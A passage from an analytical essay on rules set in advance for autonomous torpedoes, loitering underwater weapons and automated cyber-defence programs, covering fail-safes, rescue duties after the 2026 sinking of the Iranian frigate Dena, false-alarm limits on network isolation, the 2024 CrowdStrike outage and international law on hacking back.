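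A third limit stops a torpedo from turning back. In March 1942 the British cruiser Trinidad fired at a German destroyer in the Arctic, and one of her torpedoes circled back and hit her, probably because the cold had affected its steering. In March 1944 the American submarine Tullibee fired two torpedoes at a transport north of Palau, and an explosion destroyed her about two minutes later. The only survivor inferred, probably correctly, that one of the torpedoes had come back. The cause is clearer for another American submarine, Tang, which sank in the Taiwan Strait that October, because men on the bridge watched her last torpedo turn. The captain tried to get out of its way, but it struck the stern and 78 of the 87 men aboard died. American submarine torpedoes then had no reliable guard against circling. Later ones could shut down if they turned too far from the course on which they were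 fired.

Such a guard is harder to write for a weapon that has to turn in order to search. Planners can instead set the torpedo to stay out of a zone around the launch point, but a submarine at ten knots moves 1.5 kilometres in five minutes and may leave the protected zone. The crew must therefore also follow a limit and keep the submarine inside the zone until the run is over.

The fourth limit, which the 1907 rule requires, covers the end of the run. Sinking the torpedo is not completely safe, since a trawler's net can bring up a live warhead years later, but it removes the danger to passing ships.

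All four limits have worked with quite simple machinery because the torpedo only has to measure its own distance, depth, heading or time, and doesn't have to recognise a ship. They mostly protect the people who fired it. Navies had a strong reason to prevent another loss like Tang's, because the dead were their own men. A neutral crew killed by a stray torpedo can't press the navy for a better design, so reviewers should be most careful when checking the limits that protect outsiders.

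### When the guidance wire breaks

Crews can steer many heavy torpedoes through a thin wire that unreels behind the weapon. While the wire holds, they can correct the course, reject a target the seeker has picked, or shut the torpedo down. If it breaks, the torpedo continues on the last instructions it received. The US policy on autonomous weapons exempts wire-guided munitions, but a break mid-run can turn one into a weapon that fits the policy's definition of an autonomous weapon. A directive therefore has to cover the torpedo running without the wire, even if the crew expect to steer it all the way.

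Shutting the torpedo down is the safer default for everyone except the crew who fired it, whom an enemy warship may now be looking for. The danger of letting it continue grows with the time left in its run. With three minutes left, a warship at 30 knots could reach any point in an area of about 24 square kilometres. With 20 minutes left, that area is about 1,080 square kilometres. If the sea holds one other ship for every 100 square kilometres, these areas contain on average 0.24 and about 11 other ships, respectively.

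If the guidance wire breaks, a reasonable rule would let the torpedo continue if the crew had already confirmed the ship its seeker was following, or if only a few minutes of its run remained and the area was clear. Otherwise it should shut down and sink. The same rule should apply when the crew cut the wire to escape or reload. By cutting it, they decide to let the weapon finish alone, and an order written beforehand keeps a frightened crew from making that decision for the wrong reason.

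### Weapons that wait

The moored CAPTOR could wait for months before releasing a torpedo for a run that took minutes. Newer designs replace the mooring with a vehicle that can move while it waits. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, describe American plans for a large uncrewed submarine that could operate for over seventy days without direct supervision, and cite a suggestion that it could carry many very light torpedoes. In April 2025, the American company Anduril announced Copperhead-M, a torpedo-like munition for large uncrewed submarines. The same year, Ukrainian developers showed an underwater attack craft with a claimed range of more than a thousand kilometres. That December, Ukraine's security service said an underwater drone had hit a Russian submarine in harbour at Novorossiysk, but Russia denied any damage.

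The legal time limit for an autonomous naval weapon depends on its category. Under the 1907 convention, an unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after whoever laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine may stay live until it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo until it misses its target. A vehicle that waits off a port for two weeks and then attacks shares features with all three. Nasu and Letts expect its category to depend on the designer's intention, so that a weapon built for a single use counts as a torpedo and a recoverable one does not. But they also see an argument for applying the torpedo rule to recoverable vehicles, since those can endanger innocent ships just as much.

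States that lay mines have to record the mines' locations and warn shipping of the danger. A navy that wants surprise therefore has a reason to call its waiting weapon a torpedo. The directive should require a record and a warning for any weapon that lies in wait, whatever it is called. Navies would lose some secrecy, but they already accept that loss with minefields, which can keep an enemy out even after everyone knows about them.

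Only warships have the right to attack in naval war, and Nasu and Letts infer that an uncrewed system without warship status is lawful only if a warship launched it and keeps enough control over it. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* reports considerable opposition among the experts updating the San Remo Manual to counting certain uncrewed systems as warships. If that view prevails, it will be hard to defend an attack by a vehicle that left its warship three weeks earlier and has been out of contact since. A weapon that is not a ship also has no right of passage through another state's territorial sea, so the directive has to mark all such waters along the route as forbidden.

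### How long the directive's assumptions last

The San Remo drafters chose not to require self-destruct devices on missiles because, according to the manual's published explanation, they felt that missiles fly too fast for a commander to reconsider after launch. That reasoning also covers a torpedo with a five-minute run, but not a weapon that lies in wait, because its commander has days to reconsider and lacks only a way to stop it.

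The facts behind an attack go out of date at very different speeds. These are rough figures for a weapon that waits for a surface ship:

| What the directive assumes | How long it is likely to hold |
|---|---|
| The target is near its last known position | Minutes |
| No other ship has entered the area | Under an hour near a shipping lane, longer in empty ocean |
| The target can still fight and has not surrendered | Hours |
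| Relief ships and hospital ships will keep to their notified routes | Days |
| The two states are still at war | Unknown beforehand |

The permission should end with the first of these that matters to the attack. The first two matter less if the weapon can recognise its target well and the navy can keep other ships out, but the last always matters. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that the fighting stops, a weapon that waits two weeks has a 13 per cent chance of outlasting the fighting, and one that waits seventy days has about a 50 per cent chance.

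Planners can deal with this by making the permission lapse unless headquarters renews it. Sparrow and colleagues point out that an uncrewed system with no link to a controller might keep fighting after the war has ended. Receiving a renewal need not reveal the weapon. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Second Geneva Convention, quoted in Just Security's *Sinking Iran’s Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026), submarines usually receive messages without answering them. A waiting weapon could receive renewals the same way, at least if it can put an antenna near the surface.

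Renewal is also safer than recall if the enemy jams the signal. A weapon that needs renewal then goes inert, and its owner loses some money, whereas a weapon that attacks until recalled stays live.

If a weapon is too deep to receive messages, its permission to attack can last only as long as the shortest-lived assumption it depends on. Near a shipping lane, this means under an hour for an attack on a surface ship. It could be a few days for an attack on a submarine in deep water that the navy has closed to its own submarines. The table also supports the doubts of Sparrow and Lucas about attacks that come days after release, since by then all but one of the facts a weapon could rely on are out of date.

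### The sinking of the Dena

On 4 March 2026 the American submarine Charlotte torpedoed the Iranian frigate Dena in international waters about 20 nautical miles off southern Sri Lanka. The Pentagon confirmed the attack and released a video of it, according to ABC News' *US sub sinks Iranian ship by torpedo in Indian Ocean* (2026). The Dena was returning from a naval exercise in India. A single torpedo reportedly sank the ship within two or three minutes, so a rule that a torpedo may only "disable" a ship gives little assurance that the ship will stay afloat. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the torpedo chose its own target, so the case is of little use for studying autonomy, but it shows a good deal about what happens to a crew after an attack.

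A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Iranian warship sunk by US torpedo participated in Indian drill*, puts about 130 people aboard the Iris Dena. Sri Lankan rescuers saved 32 and recovered 87 bodies. Hindustan Times' *What led to the sinking of Iranian warship Iris Dena* (2026) gives a crew of 180, which would leave about 60 missing. The frigate sent a distress call at 5:08 a.m., and the Sri Lankan navy arrived to find only oil patches, life rafts and people in the water.

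Kraska (2026), in *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law*, and writers for Just Security consider the frigate a lawful target. Iran rejects this, and PressTV's *Iran FM vows legal action against US over torpedo attack* (2026) reported in June that Tehran would pursue the case through legal and political channels. Lawyers outside Iran have mostly argued about the survivors. Experts interviewed for the Associated Press' *The US attack on an Iranian warship did not violate international law* (2026) said the attack appeared lawful, but that it was unclear whether the submarine had done enough to rescue survivors.

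Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to a conflict, after each engagement, to take "all possible measures" without delay to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick, including enemy sailors. The US Navy's handbook applies this duty to submarines as far as military needs permit. If a rescue would put the submarine in undue additional danger or keep it from its mission, the crew should, at the first opportunity, report where survivors may be to a ship, aircraft or shore station that can help. The ICRC's commentary adds that a submarine with no room for survivors may still be able to leave them rafts, food or water, and to call for help once it has moved away.

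The Just Security article found no sign in most public reports that the Charlotte called for help. US Indo-Pacific Command said only that American forces had "planned for" life-saving support, which Sri Lanka provided. The article nevertheless concludes that the United States did not breach its duty, because the Dena's own distress call brought rescuers within the hour and the Americans almost certainly knew this. It acknowledges that its account of the facts is incomplete. The conclusion is plausible for this sinking, but it depends on the frigate having sent a message in its last minutes afloat, close to a neutral coast with a navy willing to respond, and planners can't count on either. Mark Nevitt, a former US Navy lawyer cited in Pearls and Irritations' *The sinking of IRIS Dena*, warns that failing to rescue enemy sailors invites others to leave shipwrecked Americans to die.

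The phrase "all possible measures" gives a commander little guidance. Opinio Juris' *The sea is still cruel* (2017) notes that submarine commanders may have to interpret it very quickly and without legal advice. A mistake could be grave, since the ICRC's commentary says that wilfully leaving shipwrecked people without help may amount to wilful killing. Much of the interpretation can be done before the submarine sails, and it is a better subject for a pre-set directive than the choice of target.

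### Whether an uncrewed vessel owes survivors more

The usual excuse for leaving survivors is the danger to the rescuers. Sparrow and Lucas argue that this excuse is weaker for an uncrewed vessel, because a rescue puts no crew at risk. If the vessel can help, the duty to rescue may be stricter than it is for a crewed ship, and might even apply while the fighting continues. They expect states to resist this, because losing the vessel could endanger friendly forces who rely on it. But they doubt that many people would accept putting a machine's safety before the lives of people in the water.

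Sparrow and colleagues probably would not extend this duty to torpedoes. Nobody expects a cruise missile to rescue anyone, and they think a "smart" torpedo that can loiter for a long time would be excused in the same way. But exempting machines that are unable to help rewards bad design, because a navy can then avoid the duty by buying such machines. Sparrow and colleagues fear that "all possible measures" could come to mean none. They add that engineers have little personal reason to prevent this. Sailors support the custom of rescue partly because they may need it themselves, but the people who design an uncrewed vessel will not be at sea with it.

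Article 18 binds the parties to the conflict as a whole, according to the ICRC's commentary, so the duty to survivors seems to rest with them and not with the weapon, which is only a tool. A state that sinks a ship with an autonomous torpedo may meet its duty with an aircraft, a crewed ship or a call to a neutral coastguard, and the torpedo itself doesn't need to carry rescue equipment. But this makes the commander's task heavier, because somebody on that side has to have arranged a means of rescue, and it is no excuse that the weapon had none. Sparrow and colleagues similarly say that people will need machines that can help with rescue in order to meet their own obligations.

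This is harder when a weapon waits a long time before attacking. A submarine's crew know when they fire that there may be survivors and where they are, but the owners of a weapon left behind three weeks earlier may not know that it has fired.

### What a directive should arrange for survivors

For a torpedo with a short run, the directive can leave the rescue to people. Before the launch, the planners should identify the nearest rescue centre and any ships that could respond, draft the message and name the person who will send it. They should specify that it be sent once the submarine is safe, and set a latest time for sending it. Sparrow and colleagues mention devices that a submarine can leave behind to transmit after the submarine has gone. With a delay of 30 minutes, a submarine moving away at five knots would be 4.6 kilometres away when the signal began. The message should go out even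 if the target has sent a distress call, since the crew can't be sure that anyone received it.

The planners also need to check that help can arrive in time. A ship 200 kilometres away takes more than four hours at 25 knots, and in water at 10 degrees people without survival suits are often exhausted within two hours. If no one can get there sooner, calling that ship may save very few people. An aircraft that can drop rafts would be better. PHAP's *Updating the ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention* notes that satellites or drones can help to find survivors. The law may still permit the attack if no useful rescue is possible, but the officer who approves it should know this beforehand and count the likely deaths in the water among those the attack will cause.

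A weapon that waits for a target needs a way to report its attack. The torpedo is destroyed in the attack, but the mooring or vehicle that released it remains and could send up a buoy to report the position. Sparrow and colleagues consider this the easiest help to provide, and think that larger vehicles could also release rafts, perhaps without surfacing. Taking survivors aboard is probably beyond present technology, because the vehicle would have to care for the wounded and keep the others from seizing it. A navy that refuses to use even a buoy, to keep the vehicle hidden, should have to justify that choice when it approves the weapon.

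Rescuers must also be able to enter the area safely. If a navy has left six weapons off a port and one of them sinks a frigate, the other five are still active when the lifeboats and neutral freighters arrive. A rescue ship that stops over the wreck may be their easiest target in weeks. The directive should therefore make the remaining weapons inert as soon as one has fired, and keep them inert until headquarters confirms that the rescue is over. The weapons can't rely on a radio order to shut down, but they can detect a nearby explosion. If they shut down because of a false alarm, the navy would lose only a chance to ambush a ship.

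## Counter-cyber systems inside the defender's own network

Defence inside one's own network fits Devitt's two reasons better than any other activity her term "counter-cyber operations" could cover. The defender has authority over the machines, knows what most of them do and can reverse most of the steps a defence program might take.

The defender also often has no time to ask anyone. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) reports that intruders can go from scouting a network to stealing its data within minutes. It describes an intruder who breaks into a public web server, guesses a weak password on a second machine, takes full control of that machine and finds the database password there. The break-in produces a single alert that looks like any other malformed request. Isolating the web server at that point would stop the attack, but it would also cut off everyone using the site. If an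 analyst takes half an hour to read the alert, the intruder has probably already stolen the data.

Defenders do not know about every device on their own networks, which accumulate forgotten test servers and equipment plugged in years ago. Microsoft sells a function that blocks the addresses of malicious devices its customers have not discovered or do not manage. Customers would not need it if their inventories were complete. If nobody can identify a machine, a defence program should do no more than block its connections.

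### Which responses may run unasked

Planners can rank responses by reach, meaning how many people and machines one action affects, and by how easily staff can undo them:

| Response | What it affects | How staff undo it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | That person's attention | Nothing to undo | Runs unasked |
| Block a connection | Traffic between two machines | Lift the block, in seconds | Runs unasked and expires |
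| Isolate a machine | Everyone who uses the machine | Reconnect it, in minutes | Runs unasked up to a cap, except on listed machines |
| Disable an account | Everything its owner does, on any machine | Re-enable it, in minutes | Runs unasked up to a lower cap, except for administrators and software |
| Shut down a service | Everyone who relies on the service | Restart it, in minutes or days | Needs a person |
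| Delete data | Anyone who needs the data later | Restore a backup, if one exists | Needs a person |

The rank of a response also depends on the machine or account it affects. Isolating the server that checks everyone's password amounts to shutting down a service, so it needs a person's approval, even though the same command isolates a laptop. Disabling the account that the payroll software uses stops the payroll. There has to be at least one emergency account that the program cannot disable, because if it disabled every administrator's account, nobody could correct its mistakes.

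A program rarely needs to delete a suspicious file right away. It can quarantine the file by moving it to a place where it cannot run, which stops the attack about as well and lets staff restore the file later. The program should also limit its alerts, because too many can hide the one that matters, as the gas alarms did for the CERBERUS supervisor.

Companies already use automatic responses of this kind. Microsoft says its Defender product can contain devices and disable accounts during an attack. It limits how long an isolation lasts, and staff can undo every action. Microsoft tries new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely. It claims at least 99 per cent confidence for containment, meaning that at most about one action in a hundred is wrong. This is the company's own figure, and an average over all customers may not hold for one with unusual software.

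### The NATO group's agent

Between 2016 and 2019, a NATO research group of scientists from 11 countries worked on software that could defend military computers by itself, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019). *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes the group's design. In its scenario, enemy malware has already entered the computers of a vehicle, ship or drone. The enemy is jamming the radio, and any crew aboard have neither the skill nor the time to fight the malware. The defensive software, called an agent, hides on a computer, observes its files and traffic, infers what is happening, plans a series of actions, carries them out and checks their effects.

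The design includes several limits that a pre-set directive would need. The agent may delete or quarantine software only on the computer it runs on, and only under rules of engagement, which someone would first have to turn into operating constraints. It may copy itself only to friendly computers, and only under exceptional conditions that people have specified. A remote controller can direct it whenever a link exists.

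Kott and colleagues warn that the agent might nevertheless "break" the computer it defends, disable important software or corrupt data. They argue that a military user has to weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. That argument is reasonable for a vehicle under fire, but it is a poor reason to let a program delete files in an office, where a slow response usually means losing money or data and someone on call can be reached by phone.

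They also want the agent to learn while it operates, because malware changes quickly. This conflicts with Wood's rule against learning during a mission. A partial answer is to let the agent learn new signs of an attack but keep its permitted actions and caps fixed. It could still start isolating the wrong machines, but no more of them than the directive allows.

The group's treatment of risk comes from a 2017 workshop in Prague, reported in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018). The report assesses risk by the impact and reach of the system that the agent affects. For a weapon, impact is the damage it can do and reach is its range. For a program on a network, reach can extend to every connected device, but it should never exceed what the mission needs. The report advises caution about relying on software boundaries and cites Stuxnet,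 a worm designed for one target that spread well beyond it. The safest way to limit reach is therefore to limit the program's credentials, because a program that holds the password to only one machine cannot isolate 10,000, whatever its instructions or errors.

Programs that each behave reasonably can cause harm in combination. The workshop's example is a set of network gateways that each slow down when traffic from a single source suddenly rises. In an emergency, all of them might slow down when people need the network most. Participants suggested giving the devices different decision rules. For critical systems, they also mentioned having three separate implementations vote on the next action, which helps only if the three do not share a flaw.

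The proposed decision procedure starts with patterns learned beforehand. If none fits, the agent tries to learn from the current situation, then, if there is a link and enough time, asks a human. If it can't ask, it searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, and if that fails too, it enters a fail-safe state that people chose before deployment. A separate review stage can reject any proposal. For a company, moving on to that search when nobody answers seems wrong. The agent should fall back on a more limited response, such as blocking a connection, because a lack of reply doesn't make a drastic action that needed approval any safer.

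The workshop also sketched a simple agent that manages decoy servers and calls for help when it detects an attack. Its score rises with the ratio of justified calls to false alarms. This is useful for measuring false alarms but omits attacks for which the agent never called, so testers would have to count those separately.

### Experiments of 2025 and 2026

Researchers mostly train defence programs in simulations, because programs that learn by trial and error make many mistakes. A common choice is CybORG, the simulator behind a series of contests called the CAGE Challenges. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes the fourth contest, in which a team of programs defends several connected networks while simulated users work on them and occasionally fall for a phishing message. The defenders lose points when an intruder damages a system, and also when users cannot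 work because a defender has blocked a network or taken a machine offline to restore it.

Language models have done well in such settings. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, reports that a defender built only on a language model matched the best trial-and-error learner entered in the second CAGE contest, with no retraining. On recorded incidents, the agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) planned recoveries that took 23 per cent less time than those planned by the larger models it was compared with, though the paper acknowledges that the evaluation needs more realistic time estimates. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes agents that check their account of an attack and their recovery plan against a working copy of the network. The paper tests them on a network of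 33 components in three attack scenarios.

Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender on eight virtual machines running real software, instead of using a simulator. Automated users on the machines browse, log in and transfer files. Every five seconds, the defender can isolate a machine, reboot it, record more detail, plant a decoy or wait. After three days of training on one graphics processor, its losses were about half those of two standard learning methods. The losses combine the intruder's progress with disruption to users, so readers can't tell from them how many healthy machines the defender cut off.

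None of these scores is a false alarm rate, the figure that someone writing a directive most needs. Mistakes are easy to make even on eight machines. In Du and Kiekintveld's scenario, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks exactly like an intruder's reconnaissance.

Their experiment also assumes that an intruder is already inside, whereas most real networks are free of intruders most of the time. Each episode lasts a little over eight minutes, so a company that divided 10,000 machines into groups of eight would run through 216,000 episodes a day across all the groups. If the defender isolated a healthy machine in only one of every thousand episodes without an intruder, it would still make over 200 wrong isolations a day. A test in which every episode contains an attack cannot detect that problem.

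Simulated networks leave out much of what makes real ones difficult, such as slow logins, commands that only partly work and services that depend on one another. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early CybORG result in which defenders trained in the simulator succeeded only 66 per cent of the time on an emulated version of the same network. Their own network is more realistic, but it is still an emulation, and its two attackers follow scripts. One withdraws at the first sign of a decoy, and the other tolerates such signs when the target is valuable. Unlike a capable human intruder, neither learns from the defender or tries to deceive its model.

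Some recent designs separate the program that interprets an attack from the rules that permit a response. *PocketAgents* (2026) calls it unsafe to let a model operate enforcement tools directly, or to turn its free-form prose into changes to the network. The model receives limited evidence and must produce a report in an approved form before a narrowly defined action can follow. In *BlueSTAR* (2026), fixed detectors act first, and a language model can then add to their response. One detector ends a user's session when an ordinary program reads the part of Windows memory that holds passwords. Another deletes an account that an intruder appears to have created with a misused certificate. Disabling the account would stop the intruder just as well, and staff could restore it if the detector was wrong.

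A gate that can only reject actions cannot add wrong ones. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such a gate cannot add disruptive false alarms under normal conditions, but gives no worst-case guarantee if an intruder manipulates the data the gate uses. The gate can also reject a correct response, so testers need to count the attacks that get through as a result.

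### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A defender's own action can cause a bigger outage than most intruders could. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to the Windows computers that its Falcon program protects, and the computers that loaded it crashed. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to large organisations that other people rely on.

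CrowdStrike's staff, not an autonomous agent, prepared and released the file, which listed patterns of behaviour for Falcon to look for. The company states that such files are separate from Falcon's AI. The case is relevant because the change took effect on millions of machines without anyone at the affected organisations approving it. A badly limited isolation rule could similarly take effect across one company's machines without anyone there approving it.

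According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new type of pattern had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier patterns accepted anything in the 21st field, so the mismatch had no effect. The new file required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. The program that checked files before release let the file through because it was designed for 21 values. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) adds that the company had trusted this check, as well as a stress test from March and four earlier releases that had worked.

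CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it did not apply these precautions to the pattern files. If it had first sent the faulty file to one per cent of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could probably have spared the rest. It has since introduced staged releases for these files, with a pause for checks between stages, and given customers more control over when the files arrive.

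The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not receive the correction over the internet. Technicians had to repair each machine by hand, and it took until 29 July to bring about 99 per cent of Falcon installations on Windows back online. Planners should therefore check that the command to undo a response can still reach the machine before they call the response reversible. Microsoft's isolation function leaves a device connected to the security services that can release it. A rule that cut every connection would require a technician to visit each device.

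### Machines on which people depend

Researchers in San Diego were already scanning hospitals' internet services to detect ransomware when the CrowdStrike outage began. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for monitoring unborn babies and heart patients. Among the services whose outages the researchers timed by scanning hospitals' addresses, 58 per cent recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days. The researchers could not see how hospital staff coped, and they did not measure injuries to patients.

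A defence program that isolated a heart monitor could stop its alarms from reaching the nurses' station, even if the bedside screen kept working. A security analyst can't tell from a network diagram whether a patient is attached to the monitor, so someone on the ward has to help decide whether to isolate it. Until then, the program may alert staff and block the monitor's internet connections, but it should not block its connections within the ward.

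Isolating industrial equipment needs similar care, because a controller may keep a pump running while its operators lose the display or the means to stop it. Shutting down the process may be dangerous or destroy the equipment, so engineers who know the plant have to choose the safe end state. The simulator in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) deducts 0.2 points for isolating a user's machine and 0.5 for isolating an operational one. A defender trained with those weights would treat isolating an operational machine as only two and a half times as bad as isolating a user's machine, and most plant managers would want a far wider gap.

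People can also overreact. In May 2021, ransomware reached the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the US east coast. The company shut its pipeline down for several days as a precaution, perhaps rightly, since it didn't know how far the intruders had got. *PocketAgents* cites the attack as an example of the damage a slow response can cause, but the fuel stopped because of the precautionary shutdown. If the company had worked out beforehand whether the pipeline could run safely without the business network, the closure might have been shorter.

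Owners usually protect such machines by putting them on an exclusion list, which stops the program from isolating them. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they can weaken the defence against serious attacks. An intruder on an excluded machine can stay there until a person acts. Owners can reduce the conflict by placing these machines on a separate part of the network and rehearsing how to run it alone. The program can then cut that part off from the rest of the network while the machines on it continue to communicate with one another.

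### Ten wrong isolations a day

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and its defence program has a daily false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for each healthy machine.

*10,000 × 0.001 = 10 wrong isolations a day*

The system would wrongly isolate an average user's machine about once in 1,000 days, and the user might hardly complain. Across the company, it would do this about 3,650 times a year, sometimes to very important machines.

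If one machine a day is compromised and the program always catches it, only one isolation in 11 is correct. For 99 per cent of isolations to be correct, as Microsoft claims for its own product, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million per machine per day. A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor is quoting the share of isolations that are correct or the false alarm rate per machine.

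Three limits change the result in different ways. Suppose staff need six hours on average to release a wrongly isolated machine. The company first adds automatic release after two hours, then an exclusion list of 300 machines, and finally a cap of three unapproved isolations in any 60 minutes:

| Limits in force | Wrong isolations a day | Machine-hours lost a day | Machines cut off at once if the detector mistakes all of them for compromised |
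|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60 | 10,000 |
| Automatic release | 10 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Release and exclusion list | 9.7 | 19 | 9,700 |
| Release, exclusion list and cap | Just under 9.7 | 19 | 6 |

Automatic release does the most to reduce everyday disruption, but it can help an intruder. In the simulator with the point deductions, an intruder can use a compromised machine again as soon as it rejoins the network, unless the defender has removed the malicious software. An intruder could therefore wait two hours for the machine to be released. The directive should allow automatic release only for machines that were isolated on weak evidence and have shown no further sign of trouble, and it should keep them away from important servers until someone has examined them. Machines isolated on strong evidence should stay isolated until a technician has dealt with them.

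The exclusion list hardly changes the totals, but without it the program would wrongly isolate one of the 300 listed machines about twice a week, and that machine could be a heart monitor. For these machines, the program should instead telephone a person who can act within minutes, day or night.

The cap makes little difference on an ordinary day, when false alarms arrive a few hours apart. If a faulty update makes every machine look infected, the cap protects the company by keeping the number of machines offline at any time to six or fewer. It also weakens the response to a real attack that spreads quickly. If ransomware reached 200 machines in ten minutes, the program would reach the cap after taking the first three offline. It should then call the person on duty, who can raise the cap, and meanwhile block only the suspicious connections of the other machines.

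An intruder who knows the cap could also use it up by setting off three false alarms on unimportant laptops before moving to the real target. Planners can reserve part of the allowance for machines with sensitive data, and have the program wake someone when the cap is used up.

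## Counter-cyber action on other people's systems

A company can easily reconnect a laptop that its own defence program has wrongly isolated. If the program disables an outside server that seems to be attacking the company, the company may not know who owns the server, what else it does or how to restart it. The lawyer Couzigou distinguishes defence within the defender's own network from intrusion into the attacker's, known as "hacking back". Devitt's two reasons are much harder to defend when applied to hacking back.

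### Who owns the attacking machine

Intruders often work through machines they have broken into or rented, so the address a defender sees may belong to the last computer in a chain. In 2024, 99.4 per cent of the attack traffic observed by Japan's police came from foreign addresses, according to *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), a briefing on the country's new cyber laws by its National Cybersecurity Office. That figure shows where the last computers were, but the attackers may have been elsewhere.

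Yamaguchi (2025), in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a legal study from a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked home and small-office routers. A hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government built it from old routers so that the group's traffic seemed to come from inside the United States. The owners' only lapse was using routers that the makers no longer supported. A program that disabled every router sending hostile traffic would have cut off households and small businesses, and the group could have hijacked other routers.

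A server that attackers use for themselves may also hold other people's data. When US Cyber Command attacked Islamic State's online propaganda, the group's files were on the same servers as civilians' files. Yamaguchi reports that, to get approval, the planners had to show they could hit only the group's data. Shutting down the whole server would have been simpler and faster, and a program built for speed would probably do that.

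Finding out who is behind an attack takes longer than finding the address it came from. Analysts compare the tools, the servers and the choice of victims with earlier attacks, but an attacker can plant traces that point to someone else. Nick Carr of Microsoft, who ran a team investigating cybercrime and ransomware for almost four years, thinks few organisations can repeatedly identify attackers correctly, including some government agencies, according to Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*. The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *テーマ別会合「アクセス・無害化措置」（第１回）議論の概要* records the view of an expert panel advising the government that it is important to work with the country where the relay is located, because it may be unclear which state is attacking.

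In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* about a programme called MonsterMind. He said it would detect the start of a foreign attack, block it and be able to fire back with no human involved. He objected that attacks can be misattributed. Someone in China, he said, could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and then "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". The agency has never publicly confirmed the programme, so his account is the main evidence that it existed. His objection is sound whether or not it did, but it applies much less to blocking than to firing back. A hospital whose address is blocked by mistake loses contact with one network and can still treat its patients.

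### When international law allows a response

The usual guide to the law is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which a group of legal experts wrote for NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. It has 154 rules with commentary, according to Schmitt (2020), who directed the work. The manual is not binding, and the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) says a planned third edition will also be "academic work, not law".

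A state may respond with force only if it has suffered an armed attack. Several states apply that term to cyber operations whose effects match those of physical force, but hardly any operation so far has had effects close to that. Planners therefore mostly need to know what a state may do without using force.

States disagree about whether entering a foreign server breaks any rule. Germany and Canada hold that an operation with negligible effects does not infringe another state's sovereignty. The African Union's common position treats any unauthorised access by a state as an infringement, even if the effects are slight, and China also counts unauthorised entry as an infringement. The same command could therefore be lawful in the view of one country but not another. A directive for action on outside systems has to list the countries where the program may act.

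If the entry would infringe sovereignty and the host country has not consented, the state that responds needs a justification. The one that most discussions of hacking back begin with is the countermeasure, as Schmitt and Watts (2021), in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures*, point out. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but is permissible because it answers another state's breach. The rules come mainly from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, whose history GCSP (2024) traces. Together with the summary by the American lawyer Deeks, they give these conditions:

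1. Another state has broken an obligation that it owed to the state responding.
2. The response suspends only obligations owed to that wrongdoing state.
3. It involves no force and is in proportion to the injury.
4. It is temporary, aims to bring the other state back into compliance and ends when the breach ends. As far as possible, its effects are reversible.
5. The injured state has first called on the other to stop, announced the countermeasure and offered to negotiate.

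The articles relax the last condition for urgent countermeasures that a state needs to preserve its rights. Some governments go further. Britain has said since 2018 that it does not accept a duty to give notice in every case, because a warning could expose its capabilities. The Tallinn Manual also says notice is not always necessary. An automatic response could probably meet this condition more easily than the others.

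The second condition is a problem whenever an attack passes through a relay. If one state attacks through a clinic's server in another, a countermeasure may excuse a breach of the attacker's rights, but not of the rights of the clinic's country. States also cannot take countermeasures against criminals whom no state directs. Many governments argue that a state breaches its duty of "due diligence" if it knows that criminals are attacking from its territory and does nothing, which would allow a countermeasure against that state. Yamaguchi notes that much about this duty is still disputed.

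A state that can't identify its attacker may be able to plead necessity instead. Michael Schmitt told the news site MeriTalk that a state "can still strike back, if you don't know who it is", provided that the attack affects its essential interests. The danger must also be grave and imminent, and the state must have no other adequate means of dealing with it and must not have contributed substantially to it. The response must not seriously impair an essential interest of another state. The Dutch government says that mere inconvenience is not enough, but that the loss of all internet access, for example, might be. Yamaguchi adds that a state will have a weak case if the attackers used a well-known flaw that the state could have fixed. The theft of a company's customer list would hardly ever justify a plea of necessity.

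### Whether a program can apply these rules

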